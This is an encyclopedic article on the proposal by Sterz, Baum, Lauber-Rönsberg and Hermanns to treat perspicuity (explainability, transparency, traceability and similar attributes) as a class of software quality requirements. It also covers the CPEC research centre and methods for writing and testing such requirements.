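# Perspicuity requirements for software systems: the proposal of Sterz, Baum, Lauber-Rönsberg and Hermanns

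## Software requirements and the Center for Perspicuous Computing

A perspicuity requirement is a demand that a software system be open to human understanding in a specified respect, for example by being explainable. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg and Holger Hermanns proposed the idea in *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* (2021), a five-page vision paper, a format for presenting a position and a direction for research. They use "perspicuity" to cover explainability, transparency, traceability, interpretability, understandability and similar properties, and argue that it is a meaningful and distinct class of quality attributes for software.

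The proposal connects requirements engineering, an established part of software development, with the research programme of the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC) in Germany.

### What requirements are for

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a software system must do and be like, writing it down, negotiating it between people who want different things, and checking the finished system against the written requirements. A requirement is a stated condition or capability that the system must meet. The system's stakeholders are the people with an interest in it, including users, operators, developers, regulators, and people such as a loan applicant rejected by a program she never sees. Glinz (2022), in *Requirements Engineering I*, a lecture course at the University of Zurich, gives two reasons for putting requirements in writing. The builders learn what the stakeholders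 need, and both sides have a basis for contracts and for acceptance decisions, in which the customer decides whether the delivered system is what it ordered.

A functional requirement specifies something the system must do, such as "The navigation device shall compute a route to any address the driver enters." A non-functional requirement specifies how well the system must work in some respect, or a limit it must keep within, such as "The device shall display the route within two seconds." The second example concerns speed, which is a quality attribute, as are security, usability and maintainability.

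The requirement "The device shall tell the driver why it is leaving the motorway" is harder to classify as functional or non-functional. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), requirements engineers treat explainability as a non-functional requirement and an aspect of software quality. *Towards explainability as a functional requirement* (2024) argues that it is functional, while conceding that the non-functional reading is the usual one. The disagreement seems smaller when the goal is separated from the means. Security is a quality, and a password prompt is a function that developers build to achieve it. Similarly, the driver's understanding of the route is a quality, and the message on the screen is one function that might achieve it, as might a better map. On this reading, explainability can still be classed as non-functional, though nearly every requirement of this kind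 will lead to more detailed functional ones.

A project that lists explainability among its requirements can set aside money and time for it. *Identifying Explanation Needs* summarises a systematic literature review by Larissa Chazette and colleagues, who found that explanations can improve a system's transparency, learnability and understandability but can also harm its performance and security and raise its development costs. A message explaining to applicants why a bank's software refused them a loan, for example, may also show dishonest ones which figure to falsify. Somebody has to weigh such effects against each other, and a quality that nobody has written down is easily overlooked. Projects on tight budgets have long skimped on maintainability and usability for much the same reason.

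*From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) draws on a literature review and interviews with developers to describe what a well-formulated explainability requirement looks like. The established criteria came up again, namely that a requirement should be unambiguous, complete and verifiable. The developers complained that real requirements had vague wording, missing test criteria and too little detail. "The system shall be transparent" has all of these faults, and it would be of little use in a contract because neither party could show that the supplier had broken it.

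A developer also cannot add explainability in a single place in a program. Groen, Deters and colleagues, in *Requirements for cross-cutting qualities*, group it with privacy among the qualities that cut across a whole system. They favour recording such qualities first as stakeholder needs, meaning expectations that depend less on a particular system than requirements do. For example, a driver may expect to understand any machine that steers for her. The requirements engineer then has to work out what a given car must do to meet that expectation.

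### The research centre in Saarbrücken and Dresden

The word "perspicuity" in this context comes from CPEC, officially Transregional Collaborative Research Centre 248, "Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems". The centre began work in January 2019 as a joint project of Saarland University in Saarbrücken and the Technische Universität Dresden. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of academic research, pays for it. According to the founding announcement, Saarland Informatics Campus' *New Collaborative Research Center*, the DFG granted eleven million euros for the first four years, of which about six million went to Saarland, and the researchers divided the work into 15 subprojects.

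The DFG extended the centre's funding in late November 2022 (TU Dresden, *Grundlagenforschung für eine verständliche Cyber-Physische Welt*, 29 November 2022). The extension provided around 13 million euros for another four years and 14 subprojects, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Collaborative Research Center on Perspicuous Computing receives another double-digit million amount*. That money runs out at the end of 2026. On 26 November 2026, TU Dresden announced in *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026) that the DFG had approved a third period, from 2027 to 2030, again with about 13 million euros. DFG (2026) reported on the same day that it was extending 20 collaborative research centres, six of them transregional like CPEC. The third period is the last because it takes the centre to the twelve-year maximum. By its end, the DFG will have spent roughly 37 million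 euros on the centre.

The centre has grown somewhat. CPEC reported having about 80 researchers during its second period, 50 of them doctoral students. TU Dresden now puts the number at around a hundred, from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. The centre's partners include the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security.

### The diagnosis

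Hermanns, who led the centre for its first six years, explained the reasoning behind it in a keynote, "Towards a Science of Perspicuous Computing", at a Schloss Dagstuhl seminar in January 2019. His abstract appears in the seminar's report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019). In cyber-physical systems, software monitors and controls something in the physical world, such as a car, a factory or a power grid.

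Hermanns observes that computer programs take a growing part in decisions that affect people, while human understanding of how these programs interact, and of what caused a particular decision, lags far behind. Users get no help in judging whether a system's behaviour is plausible. Even experts can hardly ever give a scientifically well-founded account of the exact reasons for a decision or of who is responsible for a malfunction. He attributes this mainly to the design of present-day systems, which compute results and pass them on but have no built-in concepts for explaining their behaviour. "They are not perspicuous", he concludes. Later in 2019 he made the same case in a keynote at ETAPS (2019), a group of European conferences on software, using the exhaust treatment of a modern car as his example.

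The claim that systems have no such concepts at all is too strong if taken literally. Programs keep logs and cars store fault codes, so there is often a record of what happened. Hermanns himself remarked in the founding announcement that cars on the road produce error messages that even garage specialists cannot understand. Systems often lack a record designed to be understood, and this weaker claim is enough for the centre's purposes.

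The incidents offered in support of the proposal do not all illustrate the same problem. The founding announcement opens with the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. According to the announcement, the sensors had detected the woman, but the on-board computer had rejected the detection as false, and experts needed weeks to find this out. If the system had been perspicuous, they would have found the cause sooner. It is much less clear that the car would have stopped. The hope expressed in the announcement, that such accidents can be ruled out, depends on engineers also noticing and repairing the weakness during development.

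In his Dagstuhl abstract Hermanns cites the fatal crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft and the diesel emissions scandal. The diesel case differs from the crashes because the software in the affected cars did what its makers intended, which was to clean the exhaust properly on the test bench and less thoroughly on the road. In *Software doping analysis for human oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2024) call this "software doping": functionality added in secret and against the user's interest. Sterz, Baum, Lauber-Rönsberg and Hermanns all contributed to that article. The makers of doped software may understand it perfectly well, while owners and regulators do not know what it does. Hermanns noted a milder form of the same obstacle in 2022: software is a "black box" partly because its content is the manufacturer's intellectual property.

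Research on perspicuous computing can supply the means to explain a system, but it takes a requirement to oblige anyone to use them. When a system is hard to understand because it is complex, better tools may be all that a willing manufacturer needs. But a manufacturer that is concealing something would have to build the component that exposes it, and is unlikely to do so unless someone else demands that component and checks the result.

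### Three phases and three project groups

CPEC aims to support perspicuity over a system's whole life, which it divides into design time, run time and inspection time. According to the founding announcement, systems should explain themselves to software engineers during development, and to laypeople when they use the software or when it malfunctions. Hermanns compared such a system to a navigation device that "not only tells us what to do, but also why".

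At design time, engineers are still building the system and can change it easily. CPEC's *Research* describes one project motivated by a weakness of classical verification, the mathematical procedure for determining whether a model of a system satisfies its specification. This procedure yields only a yes or a no, which is often unsatisfactory in practice because engineers still have to find out what went wrong after a "no" and may wonder what a "yes" is based on.

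For run time, when the system is in operation, the centre has a finished app that lets drivers inspect the software of their own cars and read, for example, a diesel vehicle's exhaust values as they drive. The example was probably chosen because carmakers had used software to cheat diesel emissions tests.

Inspection time comes after a malfunction, or when somebody wants to optimise the system. An investigator then depends on recorded data, which are only as reliable as the program that recorded them. One CPEC project is therefore developing a "verifying compiler for monitoring", which translates monitoring instructions into a running program and is meant to give high confidence that the recorded behaviour is what actually happened. The project also plans what-if analysis, which would let an inspector explore how events would have gone under other conditions.

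The projects are divided into three groups by type of work rather than by time period. "Analyse & Explicate" develops techniques for identifying and setting out causes and effects in a system's behaviour. "Construct" works on methods for building systems so that people can grasp, at a high level, which factors determine what the system does. "Explain & Interact" draws on visualisation, language processing, psychology and law to help different kinds of users design, control and inspect the systems. This group includes a project on law and societal risk.

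The group names rest on a distinction between explication and explanation. DFG's *TRR 248*, the funder's public record of the centre, describes a two-step scientific approach. Formal methods first produce mathematical explications, which are precise structures that capture why a system behaves as it does. Research on human-computer interaction, visualisation and natural language then turns these into explanations that a person can follow. For example, a proof that a brake controller reacted correctly is an explication, and someone must translate it before it explains anything to the passenger. A project might produce sound explications but fail to translate them, or it might produce a fluent explanation with no sound explication behind it, which would arguably be worse.

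### The authors and the workshop

Sterz, Baum, Lauber-Rönsberg and Hermanns, who wrote the 2021 paper, come from computer science, philosophy and law. Hermanns is professor of computer science at Saarland University, where he heads the Dependable Systems and Software group. He was CPEC's spokesperson until December 2024, when Raimund Dachselt of TU Dresden took over. Sterz holds a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in philosophy, and she joined Hermanns's chair in July 2019 as a doctoral student. According to her Saarland University page, she is the main lecturer of "Ethics for Nerds", a course that teaches philosophy and ethics to computer scientists. Baum, who taught the course with her and Hermanns for several years, also works across philosophy and computer science. Lauber-Rönsberg is a professor of law at TU Dresden.

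Lauber-Rönsberg is not listed among the participants in the centre's founding announcement, but she is in the announcement for the second period, and she and Hermanns now lead the project on law and societal risk together. The paper dates from September 2021, between the two announcements, so the four were writing about perspicuity as a possible requirement for systems before the second period began.

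Sterz and colleagues presented the proposal at the First International Workshop on Requirements Engineering for Explainable Systems (RE4ES), part of the 29th IEEE International Requirements Engineering Conference. The conference was nominally in Notre Dame, Indiana, but took place online. In the proceedings, their paper directly follows the organisers' two-page *Welcome to the First International Workshop on Requirements Engineering for Explainable Systems*, in which Brunotte, Chazette and colleagues (2021) argue that requirements engineering methods can add much to explainability research, and that requirements engineers must in turn develop techniques that fit the needs of other communities. Timo Speith, one of the six organisers, was at Saarland University. He and Sterz were also co-authors of a second paper in the workshop volume, on trust and explainability.

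In a notice of 26 April 2021, *First International Workshop on Requirements Engineering for Explainable Systems (RE4ES)* (2021), CPEC encouraged its readers to submit papers and welcomed the workshop as an attempt "to bridge the gap between Requirements Engineering and Perspicuity". The organisers' own text, reproduced in the notice, refers only to explainability. The broader term "perspicuity" was CPEC's, and Sterz and her co-authors used it in their title.

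## The proposal to treat perspicuity as a class of quality attributes

The abstract of *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* lists explicability alongside the five attributes already named and ends the list with "and the like", so others may belong too. The proposal contains two claims that need separate treatment. The first is that the term "perspicuity" covers all of these attributes. The second is that they form a meaningful and distinct class, and this is the claim Sterz and her co-authors set out to argue for.

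Anyone can coin a word for any collection of attributes, so having a word for them doesn't show that they form a meaningful or distinct class. For a class to be meaningful, its members must have something in common that matters to engineers deciding what to require of a system. For it to be distinct, the classes those engineers already have, such as usability and security, must not serve the same purpose. If perspicuity is distinct, a project that has dealt thoroughly with usability, security and maintainability has still left something out; otherwise, the word is just a handy abbreviation for attributes those classes already cover.

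Readers of a vision paper should expect arguments for such claims, not measurements. In *A Never-Ending Story*, Leite (2025) calls his own essay on requirements a vision paper because it contains beliefs that he justifies by argument and that are likely to provoke discussion. The public abstract of the 2021 paper contains the two claims but not the argument for them, and Saarland University's repository lists *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* but has no copy of the text. The tests that follow are therefore not taken from the paper, though Sterz, Baum, Lauber-Rönsberg and Hermanns may have anticipated some of them.

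### Six words and a car-park barrier

Suppose a small program controls the barrier of a residents' car park. A camera reads the number plate of each arriving car, and the program looks for the plate in a list of permits and applies a few rules to decide whether to raise the barrier. One evening the barrier stays down for a resident who has paid.

The program has traceability if somebody can reconstruct how it reached that result. In PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, a European guideline, traceability means documenting the data and processes behind a decision, so that people can find out why a decision was wrong. This generally requires logs, according to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020). Software engineers also use the word in a different sense, for the links between a requirement and the code that implements it.

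In a loose sense, transparency means making information about a system's inner workings available for scrutiny, which the car park's operator could do by publishing the code. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey from which several later works take their definitions, uses a stricter sense, in which a model is transparent if it is understandable by itself. A model is understandable if people can grasp its function without having its internal structure explained. The survey treats interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active one, which covers anything the model does to clarify its internal functions.

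Under the fuller definition in *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021), a system is explainable if some explainer enables a particular addressee to understand a particular aspect of it in a particular context by giving information about that aspect. Explicability has the loosest meaning of the six words. Socitm, a British association of public-sector IT professionals, uses it in its guidance *Explicability* to cover explanations of a system's workings and outputs, as well as trustworthiness, accountability and public scrutiny. A technical specification from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, links it with documenting the system's purpose.

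A system can easily have one of these attributes and lack another. If the barrier program keeps a complete log, a technician can open it and find that the camera read a B as an 8, that the misread plate matched no permit, and that the program applied its rule for strangers. The decision is then fully traceable, but the resident knows only that the barrier is down. If the program instead keeps no log but displays "Plate not recognised, please drive closer", the resident understands, but nobody can check the next morning whether the message was true.

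*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) illustrates a related point with an object falling from a table. The event is transparent, but how much an observer understands of it depends on how much physics she knows. Similarly, understandability and explainability depend on the observer, while traceability and loose transparency do not.

Explainability may not belong to the program alone, since an attendant could read the log and tell the resident about the misread letter. If so, the operator could satisfy the requirement "The barrier shall be explainable" by hiring an attendant. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, discuss a patient who can follow a diagnostic program's findings only when a doctor explains them. Their definition allows such a system to count as explainable, though they limit their work to systems that explain themselves directly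 to the end user. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, distinguish the system that gives the explanation from the system being explained, so a smart-home app can explain the behaviour of a coffee machine.

### Whether the class is distinct

A common aim, common methods or common conflicts with other qualities could justify grouping quality attributes into a class. For perspicuity, the most plausible justification is the common aim of human understanding. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2020), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, reviewed research on human-computer interaction and concluded that terms such as transparency, interpretability and explainability all express a vision of helping users understand. Speith (2023), in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, a doctoral thesis from Saarbrücken, found the same emphasis in a set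 of quotations that otherwise contradict one another. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, counted keywords and found that "understand", "user" and "system" recur in definitions of explanation, explainability and explainable AI. This is weaker evidence of a common aim, since people can use the same words to mean different things.

Traceability fits the aim less well, because a log doesn't help anyone understand a system until someone reads it. It belongs to the class as a means to understanding, and PANELFIT accordingly treats it as something that makes explanation and auditing easier.

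Usability is the quality attribute closest to perspicuity. Eiband and colleagues describe the opacity of intelligent systems as a violation of established usability principles, which suggests that a usability specialist might regard the whole list as part of usability. But people can use something well without understanding it, as most drivers use a gearbox, and they can understand something that is tedious to use, such as a long paper form. Probably the best argument for calling perspicuity distinct is that many of the people who need to understand a system never use it. A perfectly usable system could still be unintelligible to both a rejected loan applicant and an accident investigator.

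Explanations can also damage usability. Chazette and colleagues found reports that explanations distract people, give them too much information, take time to read and sometimes lead them to accept a wrong suggestion. Explainability could still be a part of usability, because parts of usability conflict with one another too. For example, step-by-step guidance helps a beginner but slows down an expert.

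Most of the perspicuity attributes involve giving someone information, so they conflict with privacy and secrecy. The barrier's log also records when each resident comes home, and published rules help people who forge number plates, just as they help dishonest loan applicants. Interpretability is an exception, because an engineer can replace a complicated model with a short list of rules without disclosing anything, though this may reduce accuracy.

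The attributes in the class mostly require different methods. Traceability requires logging. Interpretability, as Speith describes it, requires techniques for matching human concepts to processes in the machine, such as showing that a cluster of artificial neurons responds to curves in a picture. Explainability requires ways to communicate the result to a given audience. A team might well need a different specialist for each. The attributes aimed at understanding do share a way of checking whether somebody has understood, but engineers already had the questionnaires and usability tests that Chazette and colleagues suggest for this.

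Documentation also overlaps with the class. Traceability, as PANELFIT defines it, consists largely of documentation. But if the operator wrote the manual before the barrier went into service, the resident cannot learn from it why the barrier stayed down on Tuesday. There is also some evidence that developers leave explainability out of documentation in practice. Model cards are short documents in which developers describe an AI model. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that none of the cards in the study contained any information on explainability, although information on what a model can and cannot do was common. This finding does not show that a document could not contain information on explainability.

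Perspicuity has its own aim but not its own methods, and the attributes in the class share only some of their conflicts. The class is still distinct in the sense that a project could meet every usability and documentation requirement and leave people unable to find out why the system did what it did. It would not count as distinct if that required no overlap with neighbouring classes, but few classes of quality attributes would meet that standard.

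### Other ways to arrange the same qualities

Someone who agrees that these attributes belong together may still prefer a different arrangement, such as the one Chazette, Brunotte and Speith presented in 2021 at the conference that hosted the RE4ES workshop. They put explainability at the centre and asked what else in a system it affects. They collected 229 papers, 104 by searching selected sources and 125 by following citations, and discussed the results in one workshop with philosophers and psychologists and another with requirements engineers. They identified 57 quality aspects that explainability might influence, for better or worse. They also cite an earlier study that found 102 catalogues of non-functional requirements, covering 86 qualities, and note that none of these catalogues dealt with explainability, so the existing headings had a gap, whether or not "explainability" is the best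 name for it.

In the 2022 version, Chazette and colleagues call transparency and understandability "foundational qualities". Explanations improve these two qualities, and many of the other effects of explanations depend on them. Chazette and colleagues thus treat transparency and understandability as effects of explainability, whereas Sterz and her co-authors list all three side by side. Both arrangements can be right, since members of a class can influence one another. But a map of explainability's effects starts from explanations, and a system can become easier to understand without any. For example, the car park's operator could scrap the complicated rules and admit every car with a permit. The term "perspicuity" leaves that option open, which helps an engineer who has not yet chosen a solution.

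Leite and his colleagues put transparency at the top. They represent it as a softgoal, a goal that a system can meet well enough but never completely. Five further softgoals support it: accessibility, usability, informativeness, understandability and auditability. Another 28 support those five. Leite insists that "help", the relation between the levels, is not decomposition. Transparency benefits from usability without containing it or depending on it. The framework therefore does not need a sharp border between understanding a system and using it, whereas the case for a distinct class of perspicuity attributes depends on one. *Towards Auditability Requirements Specification Using an Agent-Based Approach* (2020) explains that the catalogue also includes mechanisms for implementing each characteristic.

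"Transparency" is a popular umbrella term. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses it to cover traceability, reproducibility and explainability. *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reports that the European Commission's expert group on AI divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. The proposal most likely uses "perspicuity" instead because "transparency" already means disclosure. An operator who publishes unreadable code is transparent in that loose sense, and if the word also named the whole class, he could claim to have met a requirement he has barely begun to address.

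The international standards give these attributes less prominence. ISO/IEC 25010, the general quality model for software, divides quality into characteristics, each with sub-characteristics. ISO/IEC 25059 adapts this model to AI systems and, according to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, adds six sub-characteristics to the product quality model. In the contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024), transparency appears both under product quality, which concerns the system itself, and under quality in use, which concerns what happens when people work with it. It is listed alongside entries such as robustness and intervenability, not as the heading of a separate group.

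This arrangement is under revision. ISO (2023) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 in June 2023, and it cites an edition of the general model that is now out of date. A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is in draft. The European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, completed its enquiry stage in March 2026 and is planned for publication in July 2027.

### The objection from vagueness

If each of the six words is loose, a word that means "one or more of these" would seem to be at least as loose. Speith gives evidence that the words are used loosely. He cites a review that collected 36 terms related to explainability, and he reproduces three published diagrams of how interpretability and explainability relate. In one, interpretability is a precondition of explainability, in another it is a subconcept, and in the third the two only intersect.

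Habiba and colleagues list competing definitions in a table. In Zachary Lipton's definition, interpretability concerns the question "how does the model work?" Habiba and her co-authors use "explainability" for the model's inner workings and "interpretability" for understanding how inputs lead to outputs. A developer who promised an interpretable system would be promising different things under the two definitions. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) describes a similar dispute. Some authors equate comprehensibility with interpretability, while others hold that a comprehensible model, unlike an interpretable one, can be opaque.

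Sources even disagree about whether traceability contributes to explainability or the reverse. According to PANELFIT, traceability makes explainability easier to achieve, but in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* explainability is a part of transparency, which in turn contributes to traceability. In August 2026 Leue and colleagues still found no universal definition of explainability. They distinguish a system's ability to make a human understand its behaviour (understandability), to present information in a human-understandable format (comprehensibility), to provide meaning in understandable terms (interpretability), and to provide information that helps a human understand (explainability). It is hard to think of a system that has one of these abilities and clearly lacks the next.

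Another worry is that a new umbrella term just adds to the competing terms. Speith has written several papers with Baum and Hermanns, but his thesis mentions "perspicuity" only as one of those terms, and he uses "machine explainability" as his own umbrella term.

The best reply is that a general term can be less vague than the terms it covers. Someone who cannot say whether a seat is a sofa or a settee can still be sure that it is furniture. Most of the quarrels over interpretability and explainability are likewise about borders within the class, and however they are settled, both attributes still help people to understand a system. A requirements engineer can therefore put "perspicuity" on a checklist, as a reminder to ask who needs to understand what, before anyone has settled the finer distinctions.

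Usability is an encouraging precedent, because engineers still use the term even though its meaning varies. Chazette and colleagues note that it may mean long-term efficiency to one developer and simplicity to another, and that a team can resolve this by agreeing on a meaning. A checklist heading still has to be turned into a specific requirement, and "The system shall be perspicuous" would be no better than "The system shall be transparent". *From Quality Properties to Practice* lists terminological clarity among the properties of well-formulated explainability requirements.

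The reply is less helpful in settling where the class ends. A sofa is clearly furniture, but it is unclear whether "and the like" covers auditability, accountability or the documentation of a system's purpose. The list names explicability, which on Socitm's definition includes accountability and trustworthiness. A system can have both without anyone understanding how it works, for instance because its maker has a long record of reliable products and accepts liability for every fault. Either such definitions of explicability are too broad, or the class includes attributes that do not serve its common aim. Restricting "perspicuity" to attributes that help someone understand some aspect of the system would remove the difficulty, but traceability would then count only where somebody is going to read the log.

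## How a perspicuity requirement can be written and tested

No system can fail the requirement "The system shall be understandable", because it does not specify who must understand what. An engineer can make it testable by stating which people must understand which part of the system, in what situation, and how many of them must succeed. These steps come from related research on explainability, not from *Towards Perspicuity Requirements*.

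### A definition with gaps to fill

Köhl, Baum and colleagues observed in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019) that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. Their long-term aim was a standard procedure for certifying software as explainable, which would require definite criteria to check. Baum later co-wrote the 2021 perspicuity proposal.

As Leue and colleagues restate it, their definition has two parts. An explanation *E* is information that, processed in context *C*, makes any representative *R* of target group *G* understand explanandum *X* with respect to aspect *Y*. A system *S* is explainable if some means *M* can produce such an explanation in that context. In symbols:

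*S* is explainable by *M* for (*X*, *Y*, *G*, *C*) ⇔ ∃*E* [*M* can produce *E* in *C*, and ∀*R* representing *G*: processing *E* in *C* makes *R* understand *X* with respect to *Y*]

An invented example shows what the letters can stand for. An employer receives 400 applications for a post, a program ranks the applicants, and a human reviewer uses the ranking to decide whom to invite.

| Variable | Meaning | In the example |
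|---|---|---|
| *S* | the system | the ranking program |
| *X* | the explanandum, the thing that needs explaining | one applicant's position in the ranking |
| *Y* | the aspect of it that matters | the reasons for the position, not the computing time |
| *G* | the target group | the employer's reviewers |
| *R* | a representative of the group | a reviewer with the usual training |
| *C* | the context | two minutes at a desk, with more files waiting |
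| *M* | the means of producing the explanation | the program itself, or a separate tool |
| *E* | the explanation | a sentence on the screen |

The word "representative" keeps the standard reasonable, because an explanation only has to work for someone with the abilities typical of the group. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, describe a navigation device that leads a driver off the motorway and straight back on because it has received a message about an accident. A symbol on the map explains the detour to the average driver. The symbol is still an explanation even if one driver lacks the typical ability to read maps.

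The definition requires a single explanation that works for every representative of the group. Probably no explanation works for a group as wide as "everyone affected by the ranking", so the employer needs separate requirements for narrower groups. Leue and colleagues distinguish the context of the event from the context of the explanation, because the program may rank an applicant on Monday and she may read about it on her phone on Thursday.

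The definition requires only that *M* be able to produce an explanation. A program that can explain every ranking, but only after an administrator switches the function on, would still count as explainable. A requirement must therefore also specify when the explanation has to appear.

### Finding out what people need to understand

Someone has to ask the stakeholders before filling in the gaps. Obaidi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared three ways of asking at a large German IT consulting company whose staff use a web-based program for personnel management. They used two focus groups of six people each, 18 individual interviews, and an online survey with 188 usable responses. Half of the interviewees and one focus group had a checklist of types of need for explanation from the start. The others, and everyone in the survey, first answered freely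 and saw the checklist afterwards. The table gives the results for those who saw it afterwards.

| Method | Participants | Distinct needs | Needs per participant | Needs per hour of personnel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Focus group | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Survey | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

The nine interviewees who had the checklist from the start named 105 distinct needs, so an early checklist may narrow what people think of. The interviews and the survey produced largely different needs, with only 25 in common, which suggests that a team relying on one method will miss many. Obaidi and colleagues recommend combining the two.

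Collecting explanation needs is evidently practical and takes little effort, but the totals are a poor guide to which needs matter. Obaidi and colleagues mention a "why-not mentality", in which people who are asked whether they want an explanation tend to say yes because they see no disadvantage in having one. About one in eight of the needs in the table's interview row concerned a missing feature, which an explanation would not supply. One engineer sorted the needs, consulting a colleague when in doubt, and nobody measured how far two sorters would agree. All the participants worked for the company, and a survey of the invented employer's staff would likewise reach the reviewers but not the applicants.

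Written documents may help when stakeholders cannot be reached or the software does not exist yet. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), 13 participants read twelve use cases, which are step-by-step descriptions of how somebody uses a system, and found 153 explanation needs by marking the steps that needed an explanation. An analyst could similarly write "Why?" beside the step "The applicant receives the result", though this need would be the analyst's guess until an applicant confirmed it.

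### Turning a need into a requirement

A sentence template is the simplest aid to wording. In *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues use one with four gaps, for the addressee, the aspect, the explainer and the context. They tried it on software that uses sensor data to identify the current phase of a surgical operation. One original requirement was for "meaningful error messages". The new version is clearly better because it names the surgeon as addressee, the error as aspect and a user interface as explainer. But although every gap is filled, the requirement still can't be tested, because the explanation must be given "in an intuitive and understandable framework".

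The guideline in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, published in June 2026, deals with this fault directly. "Intuitive" is on its list of words to avoid. To make a requirement verifiable, the writer should specify times, counts or percentages. To make it complete, she should state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. Applied to the ranking program, these instructions might lead to three requirements:

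- For the rejected applicant: "When an applicant opens her rejection notice, the portal shall name the criterion that lowered her position most. In a test with people who have applied for similar posts, at least 80% shall name this criterion correctly after one reading."
- For the human reviewer: "When a reviewer opens an applicant's file, the program shall display the main reason for the applicant's position. At least 80% of reviewers shall identify the main reason within two minutes."
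- For the auditor: "For every ranking of the past two years, the program shall supply the input data, the program version and the weight of each criterion. An auditor shall be able to recompute 50 randomly chosen rankings from this material without a discrepancy."

All three are perspicuity requirements, but the auditor's concerns traceability and the other two concern explainability, so their tests are quite different. The auditor's test needs no comprehension score because it checks whether the recomputed rankings match. The employer and the figures are invented. In a real project, the parties would have to negotiate the 80%, and might well want a higher figure for reviewers, who can still correct a mistake, than for applicants. The definition itself contains no percentage, since it requires that any representative of the group understand. The 80% threshold is a practical concession that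 allows the requirement to be met even if up to one ordinary reviewer in five fails to understand.

The guideline is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Twenty practitioners rated 21 candidate properties, and the researchers kept ten. They left out correctness, although the practitioners valued it highly, because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what a stakeholder needs. Six practitioners then wrote three requirements each by hand and three with a tool that uses a language model to draft and check the text. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Everybody worked by hand first, so practice may account for part of the gain. Eighteen software developers compared the results and found no significant difference in quality.

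The participants followed the guideline in both halves of the experiment, so the study shows that a tool can save time, but not whether the guideline produces better requirements than no guideline. Nobody built the features and tested them on users either. One of the weakest requirements written with the tool was very close to what the guideline is meant to prevent. It was for explanations to make the interface of a mathematics app "easier to understand", without specifying which parts were difficult or how to check the result.

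### Testing the reviewer's requirement

Suppose the employer tests the second requirement with 30 reviewers. Each opens a file and has two minutes to identify the main reason for the applicant's position. If 27 succeed, the rate in the sample is 90%, above the required 80%.

However, the employer wants to know about its reviewers in general, and another 30 might have done worse. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate at which 27 or more successes out of 30 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 27 or fewer would be that rare. Here the interval runs from about 73% to 98%. Since 80% lies inside it, the test has not yet shown that the program meets the threshold. If the true rate were exactly 80%, about one test in eight would still produce 27 or more successes.

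To lift the whole interval above 80%, the employer would need at least 29 successes out of 30. Even a program with a true success rate of 90% would achieve that less than one time in five. A larger sample is fairer. With 90 successes out of 100, the interval runs from about 82% to 95%, and the program passes. The requirement should therefore state the sample size and the rule for passing. Otherwise the supplier could cite the 90% as a pass while the customer cites the 73% as a failure, and both readings would be correct. An employer with only 30 reviewers could avoid the problem by testing them all, though the result would hold only for those reviewers and the files they saw.

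What the reviewers are asked matters as much as how many of them there are. Bohlender and Köhl distinguish understanding something from only feeling that one understands it, so asking reviewers whether they found the explanation clear would not be enough. They suggest measuring the effects of an explanation, for example whether an engineer can find and repair a fault after reading it. They also warn that an engineer who is simply given the repair may apply it without understanding the fault. The reviewers' test has the same weakness, because if the screen displays "Main reason: no driving licence", a reviewer can pass by reading it aloud. A harder and more informative question would be where the applicant would have stood with a licence.

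### Explanations that people understand and that are false

A more serious gap in a comprehension test is that reviewers can pass it even when the explanation misdescribes the system. Suppose the program ranked an applicant low because of her postcode, but the screen gave the reason as "too little work experience". All 30 reviewers could pass if the testers took the correct answer from the screen, but all 30 would probably fail if the testers took it from the program's actual calculation, even though the reviewers understood the explanation equally well.

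In *How to Evaluate Explainability?* (2022), Speith proposed three criteria for the information a system supplies, and his thesis develops them. Comprehensibility means that people can understand the information. Fidelity means that the information accurately describes the system, including the real reasons for its decisions. Speith allows simplification, but "outright lies should never be told". Assessability means that the information lets someone judge whether the system meets a particular goal, such as fairness.

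Speith illustrates the need for fidelity and assessability with two hiring systems that both rank an applicant called April last, one because she is the least qualified and the other because she is Black and a woman. The rankings are identical, so a person checking for discrimination has to know the true reasons. Assessability is a separate demand because an explanation can be clear and true but useless for the purpose. "April scored 41 points out of 100" might be accurate for both systems, so it would not help anyone tell them apart.

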